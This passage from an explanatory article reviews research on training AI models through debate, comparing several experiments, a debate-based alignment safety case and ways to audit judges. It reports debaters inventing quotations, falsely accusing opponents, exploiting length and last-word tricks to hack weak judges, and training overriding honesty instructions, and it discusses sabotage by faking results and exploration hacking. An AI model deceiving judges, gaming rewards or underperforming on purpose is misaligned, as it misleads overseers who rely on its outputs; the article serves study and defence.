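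The debates themselves were less impressive and could hardly be called exchanges of reasons. Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and Alice answered in bold type and capital letters. It is encouraging that the training worked anyway.

Bob could also disrupt the training by writing longer critiques. In preliminary runs with no length limit, his critiques grew until he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The judge favoured length, as earlier judges had. Penalties for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words fixed the problem, though even 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers now expect debate training to produce judge hacking by default unless the rules restrain the debaters.

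Training overrode Bob's instruction to be honest. His standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but he received more reward when the judge rejected them. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, training overrode that instruction too, because right answers still won more often.

In a post about the work, the DeepMind team compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney. They accept that he may lie because they keep only Alice's first answer after training. This is reasonable if his lies hurt wrong answers at least as much as right ones, which depends on the judge.

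### When the critic misleads the judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment in which the critic did mislead the judge. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics with a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. Training with debate made the proposer more accurate than training with the judge alone, but less accurate than training with verified answers. As training went on, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

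The critic had learned to condemn every solution, good or bad, in emotive language. In the longer version of the debate, it also learned to agree with the proposer at first and attack in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A judge as strong as the debaters resisted longer, but its verdicts drifted in the same direction.

The proposer improved even though the judge got worse, probably because the algorithm compared each solution's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose half of the attempts are right, and the critic's bluster cuts the judge's acceptance rate from 80% to 20% for right solutions and from 20% to 5% for wrong ones. The average falls from 50% to 12.5%, so a right solution's advantage over the average shrinks from 30 points to 7.5. The training signal is weaker but still favors right solutions. If the bluster made the judge accept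 right and wrong solutions equally often, the proposer would learn nothing about which were right, and if it made the judge accept wrong ones more often, the proposer would learn to be wrong.

The gain in accuracy needs confirming because it comes from a single run of each method, and the researchers put more effort into the debate prompts than into the comparison method. With the stronger judge, the methods gave similar accuracy.

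Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) raises the question of whether the critic needs training at all. Gould and colleagues imitated training by choosing among a model's drafts, without changing the model. For each of 28 questions, which included programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge scored the results, and the researchers could then favour the proposer's best drafts, the critic's best drafts or both.

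On the programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, but choosing the critic's most damaging critiques made almost no difference. In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers reported that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while selecting the harshest critiques added little in most settings.

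| | DeepMind | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the debaters improved | Training | Training | Selection from many drafts |
| Problems | Left the model room to improve | Mostly within the model's reach already | Chosen because the model often failed |
| Main judge | Somewhat weaker, reasoned at length | Much weaker | Weaker, answered in one word |
| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, several hundred words | One to three paragraphs |
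| Effect of the critic | The judge and the accuracy held up | Accuracy rose while the judge got worse | Adding a critic usually helped, improving it hardly did |

The length limit is the most likely reason DeepMind's judge held up and the one in Wells and colleagues' experiment didn't, because DeepMind's critic also came to dominate when its length was unlimited. The judge's strength probably matters too, since Bob's bluffs easily swayed DeepMind's weakened judge. Wells and colleagues partly blame the critic having the last word, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Bob also spoke last in DeepMind's main debates. The DeepMind researchers point instead to the easier problems, since a model that can already solve most of them has little left to learn except persuasion. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain.

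The difference between selection and training may explain why Arcadia's result seems to conflict with DeepMind's preliminary runs, in which a critic that didn't train alongside Alice was no better than no critic. Selection only picks from what a model already writes about a given question, whereas in training the proposer can discover what a fixed critic overlooks and use it on every question. Arcadia's sample was also too small to detect a modest benefit from a better critic. For now, a developer has more reason to train the critic than to leave it fixed, and could test with little compute whether averaging over several critiques helps.

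### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what a safety case based on debate training would need. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours and sends out a research paper, then its operators reset everything. The argument has four claims.

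1. *Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.* Neither debater could gain much by changing strategy. The judge has to reward better play consistently enough for the debaters to find it. The developer also has to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them.
2. *An agent that plays well is almost always correct.* This claim demands the most of the judge. Random errors should average out, but the judge's regular errors must stay below a known limit. Because people can't judge every debate, an AI model stands in for them, so its departures from human judgement need a limit too. The rules must also defeat obfuscated arguments.
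3. *The agent stays correct in use.* Debates and training continue during deployment, so the judge has to remain reliable on whatever new questions the work throws up.
4. *The few remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.* The judge may miss some bad actions, provided that serious harm would take more of them than the agent could get away with.

The fourth claim depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the agent makes 200 decisions in a run, gets 1% of them wrong, and would need ten bad decisions to sabotage the research. If the errors are independent, ten or more will occur in about one run in 25,000. But a developer would see the same 1% error rate if the agent got every decision wrong in one run in 100, because that run concerned a topic on which the judge is always mistaken. The sketch also has the company use a paper only if it passes several debates, but repeating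 the debate doesn't remove an error that the judge makes every time.

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody could make a strong argument of this kind with 2025 methods. They had no reliable way to rule out exploration hacking, and they expected good human judgement to be among the hardest parts.

Later experiments bear mainly on the first two claims. For the first, the DeepMind team had debaters from different stages of training play one another. Both roles improved early and then levelled off, with no sign of cycling between strategies. This is mildly reassuring, but they levelled off below the ceiling set by verified answers, so better play may be possible.

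The sketch relied on prover-estimator debate, which was designed to resist obfuscated arguments. An early attempt to train models to debate this way failed. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used models of one to eight billion parameters on questions about long stories. The estimator's probabilities didn't become reliably more accurate, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. Its sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a basic mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach. But they also list small models and shallow debates as limitations, and those could explain the failure equally well. Brown, Kirch and colleagues also warn about exploration hacking, because they found that weaker judges and longer debates slow the correction of deliberate underperformance.

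The evidence on the second claim conflicts. DeepMind's judge stayed accurate under pressure, but the judge in Wells and colleagues' experiment didn't. Both were AI models assessing mathematics, where errors are unusually clear-cut. Human judges may not be safer to rely on. Liu and colleagues found that in debates containing rhetorical tricks, the most confident readers were right less than half the time. None of these experiments tested the third or fourth claim.

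### An audit before use

Before training on a judge's verdicts, a developer can test the judge and critic on questions with known answers, drawn from the kind of work the model will do.

Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring the critic's advantage over the judge on a small labelled sample, and using debate only where the critic has an advantage. The sample still has to be large enough to measure that advantage reliably. With 200 questions, if the critic is right on 80%, the judge is right on 70%, and exactly one of them is right on 30%, the margin of error on the ten-point gap is about seven points. The judge also has to be good enough to use the critic's help, since Elasky and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

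The judge should check the critic's claims, and a correct verdict doesn't prove that it did. In one debate that Arcadia Alignment published, a program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point of a network. The critic tried the formula on the simplest interesting case, a walker who starts between two end points. The formula gives 6, and the critic said the right figure was 4. The judge gave the program a zero probability of being correct, compared with 59% after a critique that found no counterexample.

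The right figure is 5. The walker reaches one end in a single step. Each trip back through the middle then takes two steps and has an even chance of reaching the other end, which adds four steps on average. The program was wrong, so the verdict was correct, but the judge had accepted a false calculation and might have accepted it against a correct program too.

A developer can test whether a judge defers to the critic by pairing correct solutions with specific but false objections, and wrong solutions with true ones. If the judge rejects both kinds of solution about equally often, the judge is deferring. Ignoring true objections is also a problem. When the DeepMind researchers rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, he learned slowly, although he could learn to recognise wrong solutions himself. They suspect that the judge was too erratic or too stubborn.

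To test whether verdicts are correct, the developer should count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately. It also helps to look for tricks before the model learns them, by taking answers known to be wrong and adding length, bold type or a remark that the judge is already convinced. If any addition makes wrong answers win more often than right ones, the model will probably learn to use it during training. A more varied jury may remove some of these weaknesses if its members don't share them.

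The developer should repeat these tests on fresh questions throughout training, beginning early, because training changes the answers the judge sees. In DeepMind's runs without a critic, impersonation was nearly universal less than a third of the way through training. If the reward rises while the Matthews coefficient falls, the developer should pause training and return to an earlier version of the model. If the judge is only rejecting more answers of every kind, as in Wells and colleagues' experiment, training can continue as long as right answers still receive clearly higher rewards than wrong ones, but the developer should review the critic's rules.

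Open-ended research and questions of judgement may offer few known answers to test with. A second judge that takes no part in training can serve as a substitute. Arnesen and colleagues detected their advisers' judge-specific tricks when GPT-4o's verdicts diverged from those of the training judge. The DeepMind researchers similarly suggest using a more powerful model as a stand-in for the truth. If the two judges disagree, that is a good reason to stop and investigate. Their agreement is weaker evidence, since they may have the same blind spots, so people should still examine a sample of the winning answers in depth.
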